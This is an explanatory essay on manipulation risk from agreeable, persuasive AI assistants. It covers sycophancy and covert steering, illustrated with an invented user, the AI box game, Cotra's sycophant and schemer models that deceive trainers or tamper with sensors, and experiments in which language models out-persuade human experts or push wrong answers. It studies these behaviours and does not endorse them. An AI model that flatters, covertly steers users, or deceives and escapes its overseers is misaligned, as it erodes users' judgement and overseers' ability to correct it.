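# Manipulation risk from highly capable AI systems that mirror users' views at scale

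## What would it mean for an AI system to manipulate people by agreeing with them?

People ask AI assistants for facts, advice, drafts and company. Researchers have found that these assistants can change people's opinions and tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. The worry about manipulation by agreement is that a system with both traits could change what large numbers of people believe and do, without their noticing or against their interests.

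Agreeable chatbots date back at least to the 1960s, when ELIZA ran a script called Doctor that turned part of a user's question back into the answer. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, recounts that users became attached to ELIZA so quickly that it startled its creator, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum. ELIZA followed strict rules within a narrow setting, whereas its successors can discuss almost anything, and many of them remember earlier conversations.

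### How developers train an assistant

An assistant runs on a language model, an AI system that learns from text and writes replies. Training has two stages. In the first, the model adjusts its internal numbers until it is good at predicting what comes next in an enormous body of raw text. That text includes novels and much of the internet, so a model can pick up manipulative ways of talking by imitation, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*.

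The second stage is post-training, which shapes how the model behaves towards users. In a common version, people compare replies and mark the ones they prefer. Developers use those judgements to train a reward model, which scores replies, and then train the language model further to make high-scoring replies more likely. People often prefer replies that agree with them, which is one reason assistants agree with users. After training, a developer or business customer can add a system prompt, a standing instruction that users normally don't see.

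### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, whether by good means or bad. Some writers use the word only for good means. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as deceiving them. The broader sense is more useful for interpreting experiments, because most experiments measure how much people changed without establishing why. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also uses the broader sense, treating manipulation as a harmful kind of persuasion that circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason.

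Philosophers have not agreed on what distinguishes manipulation from other influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families. In one, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. A strict version of this account covers hypnosis and subliminal advertising, if they worked as claimed, but almost nothing that people do to each other in daily life. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defend a looser version in which manipulation is hidden influence, meaning that the target is not aware of how it works and could not easily become aware. Their version includes gaslighting and the framing of choices but not guilt trips, since the target of a guilt trip usually knows what is going on.

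On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or attention fixed on the wrong thing. This covers guilt trips, which produce more guilt than the facts deserve. Nagging produces no such error, but most people would call it manipulative. It fits the pressure account, on which a manipulator penalizes refusal without going so far as coercion. Few defenders of the pressure account think it covers every case. Shlomo Cohen and some others have given up on a strict definition and treat manipulation as a matter of degree, depending on how closely a case resembles clear examples.

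Borrowing from the first two families, we can provisionally define manipulation as influence that works by deceiving people or getting round their judgement, so that they could not endorse it if they saw how it worked. This definition leaves out open nagging, which is a real gap but a small one for this subject, because an assistant that agrees with its user has little reason to nag.

All of these accounts describe a human manipulator who has motives and some awareness of them. For AI systems, Carroll and colleagues propose four criteria that do not assume the system has a mind.

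- Incentive: influencing people raises the reward that the system receives in training. This can be made exact with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for the system's decisions, for features of the world, and for the quantity that training maximises. An incentive to influence a person's beliefs exists if some path runs from a decision, through those beliefs, to that quantity. With an assistant trained on approval, the path would run from the reply, through what the user thinks of it, to the score.
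- Intent: one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. The criterion carries no claim about consciousness or moral status. One possible test is whether the system changes its tactics when the old ones stop working, so as to keep its hold on the person.
- Covertness: the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
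- Harm: the person would have been better off, on balance, had the system not acted. Somebody has to decide what would have happened otherwise, and people's opinions drift anyway.

Whether a system counts as manipulative depends on which of the four conditions a definition requires. Suppose a system hits on a covert and harmful tactic once, by accident, while trying out behaviours in training. It has manipulated someone unless the definition requires intent. Software that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster has an incentive to change what they believe, and does so by design, but it counts as manipulative only if the definition ignores harm and consent. Guilt trips are also hard to classify, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) recommends covertness as a good but imperfect proxy for manipulation.

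A system can also manipulate someone when every sentence it says is true. Similarly, a person can keep a friend from flying by sharing accurate reports of recent crashes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers instructed a language model to get participants to sign a petition without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. A model can follow that instruction while stating only facts and still meet the covertness criterion.

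### Sycophancy, mirroring and steering

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user beyond what the facts warrant. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) distinguish between informational sycophancy (confirming that Sydney is the capital of Australia), cognitive sycophancy (agreeing that one failed exam has ruined a future) and affective sycophancy (stoking a user's anger at a colleague). They also stress that a model's sycophancy is an unplanned by-product of its data and training, unlike the flattery of a person who wants something.

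Mirroring is the form of sycophancy in which an AI system gives users' own views back to them, whether they stated those views or the system inferred them. Some researchers use the word more widely, for any reflection of a person's style, mood or values, and count sycophancy as one part of it. Outright agreement is the most visible way to mirror, but there are others. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agreement from perspective sycophancy, where a model adopts the user's point of view without endorsing anything. For example, it might summarise a news story from a conservative angle for a conservative reader. A system can also mirror users by choosing which considerations to raise, even if each one is sound. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), where people talked over choices with a chatbot, 62% of the considerations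 it raised favoured the option they already leaned towards.

Steering means moving a user towards a position that the system, its developer or a third party has chosen. Mirroring has no such target because it follows the user's own views.

### One user, three assistants

Ana, an invented user, rents a flat, has read a little about housing, and half believes that her city should cap rents. Over a few weeks, she discusses the idea with an assistant.

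Suppose the assistant informs Ana by explaining what a rent cap does for people who already have a lease, what it may do to the supply of new flats, and where economists disagree. It then asks which of these matters most to her. Ana may end up supporting or opposing the cap. Either way, she would have no objection if she later learned why the assistant included each sentence.

Now suppose the assistant only mirrors Ana's view. It praises her instinct, puts her view into better words than she had, and gives three reasons in favour for every one against. It has no position on rents and would have done the same for her landlord. After a few weeks, Ana is much surer of her opinion but knows hardly more about the case against it.

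A third assistant begins the same way. Once Ana relies on it, it suggests that someone as fair-minded as she is will have noticed that the real culprit is the planning code. It also suggests that supporting an upcoming ballot measure to abolish the code follows from what she has always believed. She did not hold that view a month ago, but it feels to her like her own conclusion.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) covers the unsteered part of this comparison. It compares a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, and two of its studies add a challenging assistant that argues back. All the assistants had the same instructions on tone and format. The neutral assistant matters because challenge may have effects of its own, so comparing only the sycophantic and challenging assistants would not show which one caused a difference.

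### Three routes to harm

Ana's second assistant made her more confident in her support for rent caps, though no one intended it to. Its replies sought her approval when her view was still half-formed, and the same process would strengthen a false belief as readily as a true one. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which chatbots rephrased and extrapolated what a user had just said, then told the user that the idea had grand implications. Those logs come from conversations that had gone badly wrong, so they illustrate the process but don't show how common it is. Krook describes an emotional counterpart, in which a chatbot reflects a user's low mood over weeks or months and deepens it through exchanges that each look insignificant.

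On the working definition, this is a borderline case of manipulation, though any damage to Ana's judgement is the same whether or not the label applies. The assistant puts no pressure on Ana. It also doesn't clearly trick her, at least on Claudia Mills's version of the trickery account, which requires the manipulator to know that the reasons on offer are bad. The hidden influence account fits better, because Ana takes the assistant's agreement as a verdict on her idea when it would have agreed with any idea, and she cannot easily find that out from inside the conversation. The closest fit is probably Michael Klenk's proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, that a manipulator is someone who influences others negligently, without caring whether the method shows them any reasons. A developer can be negligent in this way even if a language model cannot.

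Ana's third assistant steers her under cover of agreement, which is the clearer case of manipulation. If she had seen that its praise was meant to lower her guard, she could hardly have endorsed the effect it had on her. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, treats persuasion and relationship-seeking as separate capabilities but notes that they often occur together, as when a system uses the rapport it has built with a user to persuade them more effectively. The system might be steering users toward a goal that came from a developer's instructions, or one that it acquired in training without anybody intending it. This kind of manipulation depends on agreement making people easier to influence, an assumption that needs its own evidence.

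The remaining route is for a third party to direct an assistant that the user already trusts. That trust need not come from flattery; it could come from months of competent help with recipes and tax forms. The third party would only need to influence the assistant's system prompt or training. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a test of this with real users. Participants received an everyday assistant that covertly argued an assigned side of a political issue, such as a universal basic income, when a conversation offered an opening. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, tens of thousands of advertisers already use the advertising platform of ChatGPT, the company's assistant. Buying an advertisement is very different from dictating an answer, but it does show that some outsiders have a reason to want that control.

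### How researchers measure a persuasive effect

To find out whether a conversation changes minds, researchers run randomised experiments. Participants rate their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Chance then decides who talks with a persuasive assistant (the treatment group) and who does not (the control group), and afterwards everyone rates the statement again. The persuasive effect, as in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), is a simple difference:

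persuasive effect = average opinion afterwards in the treatment group − average opinion afterwards in the control group

If ratings are scored so that higher means closer to the side the assistant argues, averages of 58 and 50 would give an effect of 8 percentage points. Random assignment lets researchers attribute this difference to the conversation, because the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, and chance differences shrink as the groups grow.

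The control group often has a conversation too, but on a harmless subject. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), a quarter of the participants chatted about travel. Half of the study's twelve topics concerned chatbots, so just using one might have shifted people's views on those topics. In the petition experiments of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, control conversations covered subjects such as recycling and artificial sweeteners.

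In field experiments, many people assigned to a persuasive assistant never raise the subject, so estimating the effect of persuasive conversations takes one more step. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assignment raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of assignment by 0.51 estimates the effect on people who had such a conversation because of their assignment. This estimate is valid only if those conversations are the only way assignment changes opinions.

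Good evidence and invented evidence can both shift opinion by 8 percentage points, so the size of a shift doesn't show which was used. The usual measure, the average change in opinion, can also miss pure mirroring altogether. If an assistant makes supporters of a rent cap 10 points more favourable and an equal number of opponents 10 points less favourable, the average doesn't change and the measured persuasive effect is zero, even though the two camps have moved 20 points further apart. To detect that, researchers have to measure each person's movement relative to the side on which they started.

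### What "at scale" means

"At scale" means that a single system talks with a large part of a population at the same time, whereas a persuasive person can hold only so many conversations in a day. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. That figure counts people who used it for any purpose, so those who discuss their opinions with it must be fewer. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) also reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

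This differs from broadcasting to a large audience in two further ways. Opponents and reporters hear a politician's speech and can answer it, whereas a conversation with an assistant usually has no witnesses, as Du and colleagues observe. The private conversations also have a common source, so if a developer changes a model's post-training or system prompt, the change reaches everyone who uses that version.

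## Why might a more intelligent system be better at manipulating people?

An assistant with a billion users would have little influence on their opinions if it persuaded badly. The argument that AI systems will persuade very well, and that some of them will use the skill to manipulate, rests on four premises:

1. It is possible to persuade people better than the best humans do.
2. What makes a system more capable in general also makes it more persuasive.
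3. The system, its developer or its user has reason to turn that skill against the people it talks to.
4. People cannot reliably notice or resist.

If all four are true, progress in AI will eventually produce systems that manipulate people more effectively than any human could. Nobody would have to design a system to manipulate people, because the skill would develop along with its other abilities. The argument does not establish when this would happen or how many people such a system would reach.

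Some of the concern remains even if one of the premises is false. If premise 1 is false, and AI systems become no more persuasive than the best human persuaders, everyone could still have such a persuader to themselves, which few people ever have. If premise 2 is false, persuasive skill comes only from training aimed at it, so a smarter model is not automatically more manipulative, and the danger depends on who does that training. If premise 3 is false, nobody has a reason to abuse the skill, but systems could still shift opinions unintentionally, as Ana's second assistant did when it made her surer about rent caps. If premise 4 is false, most attempts at manipulation fail, but some people would still fall for them, and habitual suspicion would lead others to reject some good advice.

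### How the argument developed

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, tried to test premise 4 with a game. People often proposed keeping a dangerous AI in sealed hardware, where it could only exchange text with its makers. Yudkowsky replied that a much smarter mind would talk its makers into releasing it. Some people could not imagine any words that would do this, so Yudkowsky played the AI in a private text chat while a doubter played the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours but could refuse for any reason. The AI player could not offer real money, and the release had to be voluntary, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right phrase did not count. Neither player could reveal what was said. Yudkowsky staked $10 on the first game and $20 on the second, and both gatekeepers let the AI out.

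Three more games followed after people offered to play for thousands of dollars. Yudkowsky's later account, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, records one win and two losses. Three wins in five games suggest that some people are too confident in their own resistance, which matters because many people dismiss premise 4 on the ground that they can't imagine an argument that would work on them. But Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and the players were few and had chosen to take part. Without transcripts, nobody can check whether a gatekeeper was convinced or just playing along. Both players were human, so the games could not test whether greater intelligence brings greater persuasive power. Tuxedage writes in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!* that winning as the AI is a lot easier than most people assume, which may mean that the wins owe much to the setting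 of the game.

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI system take control of the world. One is social manipulation, which the system could use to escape human control, win support and encourage people to do what it wanted. The others are strategy, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Bostrom counts a power as "super" only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. But a system would not need to start out with social skills, because one that was good at AI research could build them.

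The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence does not necessarily bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size preceded humanity's rise to dominance. Davis replied that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect, and that a superintelligence might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse.

By 2020, writers on AI risk were also discussing persuasion tools far less capable than a superintelligence. These included software that tests messages on an audience, news feeds that select what people read, chatbots, and software that coaches a human persuader during a conversation. On this view, even small improvements in these tools matter if they outpace people's defences, and the risk doesn't require an AI system with its own goals. The motive in premise 3 can come from a political campaign, or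 even from users who apply the tools to themselves to strengthen what they already believe.

*Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) proposed tests for highly and moderately competent AI persuasion. In the test for highly competent persuasion, a person is told that a charismatic AI avatar may lie and can fake videos, then talks with it for as long as they like. The system passes if there is an even chance that the person trusts it over other sources of information for the next few days. Moderately competent persuasion is slower and looks more ordinary, and Barnes described two kinds. A companion passes if, after some months, it has an even chance of forming an emotional bond with its user and affecting their opinions as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner would. An assistant passes if its accuracy on things people can check leads them to rely on it for things they can't, so much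 that they let it filter their news. Barnes gave a 15% chance that highly competent persuasion would be possible at least a year before AI could make long-term strategic plans, and 30% for each moderate kind, but called these "very made-up numbers".

*Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* (Cotra, 2021) argues for a version of premise 3 that doesn't require a developer or user with bad intentions. In its analogy, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, judging only by interviews and work trials. Some applicants are saints, who want what is best for the child. Others are sycophants, who do whatever pleases the child in the short run, or schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. All of them can pass any test an eight-year-old is likely to devise.

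People who train a model more capable than themselves by rewarding what they approve of are like a child judging adults. Because they sometimes approve of things that only look good, training could produce a sycophant. Cotra uses this term for more than flattery, since such a model might also cover up bad news or tamper with the sensors its evaluators rely on. Training could also produce a schemer. The model would first acquire some other goal that happened to go along with approval, then learn enough about its situation to infer that its trainers would correct that goal. It would behave well until they no longer could. Both types have reason to deceive people, but only the schemer would do so to pursue a separate goal of its own.

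In October 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a short social media post that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman in general (Lee, 2023, *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*). The post gave no argument, but if he is right, a system could be dangerously persuasive while still worse than people at many other things. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025), Altman was more worried about accidental AI persuasion than about an intentional takeover. The risk of accidental influence does not depend on premise 3.

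A more recent essay, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, lowers the bar for premise 1 by arguing that an AI system only slightly more persuasive than people could gain enormous power by helping ambitious humans to rise, and that the heads of AI companies would be its first targets. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that AI already persuades better than skilled humans in written conversation, so whether it can do so is no longer the main point of dispute. How far it could surpass them is still an open question.

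### What a more capable system could do better

A persuader who knows more can answer more objections, and language models can supply a relevant fact in seconds on nearly every subject that people argue about. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that arguments packed with information persuaded people most, but that the most persuasive arguments also tended to be the least accurate. It seems that a system can persuade people partly by appearing knowledgeable, even when some of its claims are wrong.

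Another possible advantage is a good model of the listener. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) attributes the persuasive potential of language models to their vast exposure to human language and to later training to produce particular reactions in users. A system that remembers earlier conversations could also work out how one person's beliefs support each other. If Ana favours rent caps mainly because of what she thinks landlords earn, a persuader who knows this can target only that belief.

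A system can also search, which means composing many candidate messages, predicting how the listener would react to each, and sending only the best. Simple assumptions give a rough idea of what this is worth. Suppose that the effects of the candidates and the system's predictions both follow bell curves, that the effects have a standard deviation of σ, and that the correlation between predictions and effects is r. Sending the most promising of n candidates, instead of a random one, then improves the average effect by

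gain = r × k(n) × σ

where k(n) is the expected largest of n draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. If σ is 2 percentage points, searching 100 candidates with perfect predictions adds 5 points to the persuasive effect. With a more modest r of 0.3, it adds 1.5 points, and searching 1,000 candidates adds only about 0.4 more. Doubling r would double the gain. Search is therefore worth little without a good model of the listener, and if all the messages on a topic work about equally well, it is worth little even with one.

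Speed makes such a search practical, because a system can compare many drafts in the time a human takes to answer. Patience helps over longer periods. Jack Clark, who writes a newsletter on AI research, quotes a study's claim that language models are free of the hesitation, changing moods and fatigue that affect human persuaders. Many copies of one system can also reach the same person through different channels. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, describes a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser makes a false claim. The same AI is also behind a think tank's report and a flood of emails from voters that seem to confirm the claim.

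Finally, a system can learn from feedback. Developers could pay people to chat with it, ask them afterwards what they think, and reinforce whatever changed their minds. Barnes calculates that $100 million would buy 30 million ten-minute conversations at $20 an hour. But people's answers straight after a chat may not match what they believe or will still believe a month later. Follow-up surveys would help, but they give slower and scarcer feedback.

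Speed, patience and copying require little intelligence, and even a simple chatbot has them, so the case for premise 2 rests mainly on knowledge, the model of the listener and search. One objection is that reading what people write teaches a system to predict them, but not how they would respond if it said something else. Learning that takes practice, either on real people, which is expensive, or on simulated people, who may not behave like real ones. If so, a model could make great progress in mathematics while its social skills lagged behind. Barnes's figures suggest that a large company could afford the practice. But the persuasiveness would then come from a decision to train for it rather than from general capability, which is why experiments on model size matter for this premise.

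### Objections in principle

Persuasion may be an activity in which extra skill soon stops helping. Noughts and crosses is like this, since even a perfect player can only draw against a careful opponent, whereas in chess the best programs beat every human. Hypnosis works mostly on people who want it to work, and successful salespeople owe much of their success to finding the right customers and making many attempts. A reader of *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that persuading others has long helped humans to reproduce, in a way that mathematics has not, so evolution may have already found most of the easy improvements.

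Barnes concedes that political canvassing has small effects, but points out that canvassers and advertisers get only minutes with each person. Partners and friends get years and probably change people's views far more, although good data are scarce. If lack of time is what limits human persuaders, a system could outdo them without discovering any new technique. It is plausible that one conversation can do little to change someone's views, but a year of conversations might still do much more.

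People may also be too unpredictable for anyone to plan around their reactions. Political experts forecast badly, and what looks like a leader's genius may be luck. This is a serious problem for a plan to win over a country in five years, but a persuader in conversation needs no such plan because it can say something, read the reply and adjust. Barnes expects persuasion over minutes or hours to be much easier to learn than acting in the world over days or years. When a system talks to many people, it may also know what works on most people of a certain kind, even if it can't predict how any one of them will react.

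For larger schemes, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests backing many human proxies and concentrating on those who make progress. This reply is weaker, because the essay's examples are Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte, and it acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail. Rivals could also back their own proxies.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubts that people are easy to fool. *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024), an 80,000 Hours interview, summarises his view that communication could evolve only if listeners benefited from it. People therefore practise "open vigilance", accepting sound arguments and trustworthy sources but checking whether a claim is plausible and who is making it. They change their minds readily on trivial matters and much less readily on deeply held beliefs. Some alarming beliefs also have little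 effect on behaviour. Mercier observes that employees who catch their boss shredding documents tend to keep quiet out of fear, whereas people who say that the CIA organised the 9/11 attacks show no fear of saying so.

Vigilance protects people best against strangers, but an assistant becomes familiar over time. In the 2026 essay, a politician dismisses the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. When the AI later suggests that a longtime aide is disloyal, a politician who judges sources by their track record will tend to believe it. A chatbot's motives are also harder to see. Lachman (2026), in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?*, points out that people know what a used car salesman wants, but a chatbot's pitch can be invisible and sound like a trusted friend. The evolutionary argument is also more about harm than falsehood,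 since people have reason to resist messages that hurt them but less reason to resist pleasant errors that seem harmless.

Familiarity might also make people more resistant to persuasion. In a study that Clark describes, a language model became less persuasive as the experiment went on, perhaps because people had grown used to its style. The model tried to persuade them repeatedly, so the result may not apply to an assistant that is useful every day and only occasionally tries to persuade.

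Rival AI systems might keep each other honest, though this is more likely to work in public campaigns than in private conversations. Rivals can answer each other in public, where they also compete for the same limited attention. Cotra reports that optimists hope to reward models for exposing each other's bad behaviour, while pessimists expect scheming models to cooperate once they are collectively more powerful than people. Even if they don't cooperate, a rival normally won't see what a system tells a user in private. If it does see and object, the user might distrust both systems, side with the more familiar one, or dismiss the dispute as a typical AI mistake. Competition might even do harm in private conversations, because developers whose customers prefer a pleasant assistant have a reason to make theirs more agreeable.

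### Where agreeableness comes in

Agreeableness is most relevant to premise 4. People become wary when a claim clashes with what they believe, or when a speaker's interests seem to differ from theirs. An assistant that repeats Ana's views gives her neither reason to be wary. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) proposes more generally that making chatbots useful may give them characteristics that bypass people's defences, even when nobody intends to deceive. This is a hypothesis, and agreeableness could instead make people warier, since they may discount praise once they notice how readily the assistant gives it.

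Agreeing with users may also bring them back. As Barnes points out, a persuader does not have to convert anyone permanently. The person only has to trust it above other sources and return before the effect wears off. An effect that fades within a week hardly matters when a canvasser calls once, but an assistant that Ana opens every day could renew it indefinitely.

None of this requires a developer who wants to manipulate anyone, since training on customer feedback tends to produce agreeable systems, as Barnes warned in 2021. But agreement by itself can't lead Ana to a new view. To win her support for abolishing the planning code, an assistant has to say something she doesn't yet believe, which risks losing the approval it earned by agreeing with her. Its earlier agreement helps it steer her only if she still trusts it after that.

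## Are language models more persuasive than people?

In written conversations with strangers, the best language models now change people's minds more than expert human persuaders do. As recently as December 2025, a review of the published experiments found no overall difference between models and people, so premise 1, that it is possible to persuade people better than the best humans do, was still supported mostly by argument rather than experiments.

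### Results up to 2025

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 people took part in 600 written debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

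GPT-4 was most persuasive when it had the personal data. The odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with their opponent were then 81% higher than in ordinary debates between two humans. This means that when one kind of opponent was more persuasive than the other, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time (1.81/2.81). Without the data, the odds were an estimated 22% higher with GPT-4, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the results) from −16% to +77%. The data did not measurably help human opponents.

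The original article concluded that personal data had made GPT-4 more persuasive. In *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported a calculation error in the comparison behind that conclusion. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the data is no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07, corrected from 0.04). GPT-4 with personal data was still more persuasive than the human debaters, but the experiment doesn't establish that the data caused this advantage.

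Nobody in those debates earned anything for winning. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), however, quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. As they worked, they chatted with a partner who argued for one of the options, and human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose it. Whether the partner had to argue for the right or the wrong answer was random.

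Quiz takers followed Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time. When the persuader argued for the right answer, the gap was small (88.6% for Claude and 85.1% for humans), perhaps because there was little room for improvement. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% for Claude and 35.4% for humans). People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right, while those Claude was misleading got 55%.

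DeepSeek v3 did no better than people overall, although it too was better at pushing wrong answers. Claude's lead over people was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point per question, while the human persuaders held steady. Most of the decline came from questions on which Claude was pushing the wrong answer. If quiz takers stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed Claude less from then on (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). The same experience with a human partner made no difference. People seem to have trusted Claude somewhat at the start, then trusted it less after they caught it arguing for a wrong answer.

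In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (December 2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel pooled seven studies, including both experiments, with a total of 17,422 participants. They converted each result into Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the standard deviation, so that studies using different scales can be combined. The pooled value was a negligible 0.02 in favour of the models, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

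But that average combines very different experiments. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons tested GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were already old by then. Seven used a single written message, so the model couldn't reply to anyone, and two asked people how effective a message seemed instead of measuring whether it changed their minds. Hölbling and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that considered the type of AI, subject and format together, and found that conversation favoured the AI by about half a standard deviation compared with single messages. That would be a large effect, but the same analysis implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, and with so many factors and only twelve data points, it may be fitting noise.

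### Models against expert persuaders

The human persuaders in the debate and quiz experiments were ordinary people recruited online, so professionals might have done better. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments that ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

In the first three experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal before and after a text chat with a partner who argued an assigned side. The partner was either a human persuader or one of several leading models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. Participants did not know which. The median conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. The models had instructions to supply plenty of information, the strategy that a 2025 study of 19 models had found most effective.

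The human persuaders fell into five classes. The expert persuaders could research their issues in advance and compete for cash bonuses of £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Selection, preparation and pay | AI's lead, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | Recruited online, not selected for skill | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | Laypeople who came through a four-round persuasion tournament; tiered cash prizes | 5.6 |
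| Elite debaters | 56 | World championship debaters; about five practice conversations each, without feedback on how persuasive they had been | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | Practice against the AI, a review of their past results, and examples of what the AI would have said | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A median of about 10,000 career conversations; £140 an hour, the issues a week in advance, and the same prizes as the tournament winners | 5.9 |

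The models' persuasive effect averaged 13.9 points in the first two experiments, compared with 6.9 for the canvassers in theirs. The models led on all ten policy issues. Of the people who started out against the assigned side, 48% supported it after talking with a model, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. Someone who moved from just below the middle of the scale to just above it would count among the 48%, so this does not mean that half of all firm opponents changed their minds.

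An average can hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. Of 318 estimates from the first two experiments, three showed a person nominally outperforming the AI at the usual 5% threshold. If every human had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, about 16 would have passed that threshold by chance. The humans within each class also differed very little, with a typical spread of around 0.7 points. Skill does matter, since the debaters did several points better than random laypeople, but there was no sign that the averages hid any exceptionally persuasive individuals.

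The debaters still trailed the AI after coaching. The gap was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 afterwards, when debaters are compared only with the AI in their own experiment. (The 4.6 in the table comes from an analysis that pools the experiments.) Coaching may have helped a little, but it was not randomly assigned, and the 6.0 and 4.1 figures come from different experiments.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its messages did close the gap. Unrestricted models wrote about 294 words per message and replied in under a second, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a constrained version of the AI, which waited as long as a debater would and aimed for an average of 51 words per message.

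Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the instruction every day:

next target = (51 − p × m) / (1 − p)

Here p is the share of the planned conversations already collected and m is the average message length so far. If a model averaged 60 words over the first half of the conversations, its target for the rest would be (51 − 30) / 0.5 = 42 words, which would bring the final average to 51.

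With these limits on speed and length, the AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted version and the coached debaters were 4.1 points less persuasive, so the AI no longer had a lead over them. Since speed and length changed together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.

### Why more claims persuade better

Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the models were more persuasive because of their claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. An unrestricted model made about 37 such claims and a constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, the groups with more claims were reliably more persuasive. Claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between the groups (R² = 0.89). The relationship was almost as strong among the human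 groups alone.

The relationship is with the logarithm of the number of claims:

persuasive effect = a + b × log₂(number of claims)

In this form, each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount, b, to the effect. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, and the unrestricted AI was 4.2 points more persuasive than the constrained one, so b is roughly 2.6 points.

Two further results support the explanation. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between humans and models was too small to distinguish from zero. The constraint also changed people's impressions as the explanation predicts. Ratings of the strength of their partner's arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, while ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by about half as much. People also found the constrained AI more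 human than the unrestricted one.

The evidence is still partly correlational. Participants were randomly assigned to the constrained AI, but nobody varied the number of claims while holding everything else fixed. An R² calculated from group averages also tends to be higher than one calculated from individual conversations, because averaging removes most of the noise. The 89% figure therefore doesn't mean that claims explain 89% of why any one person changed their mind.

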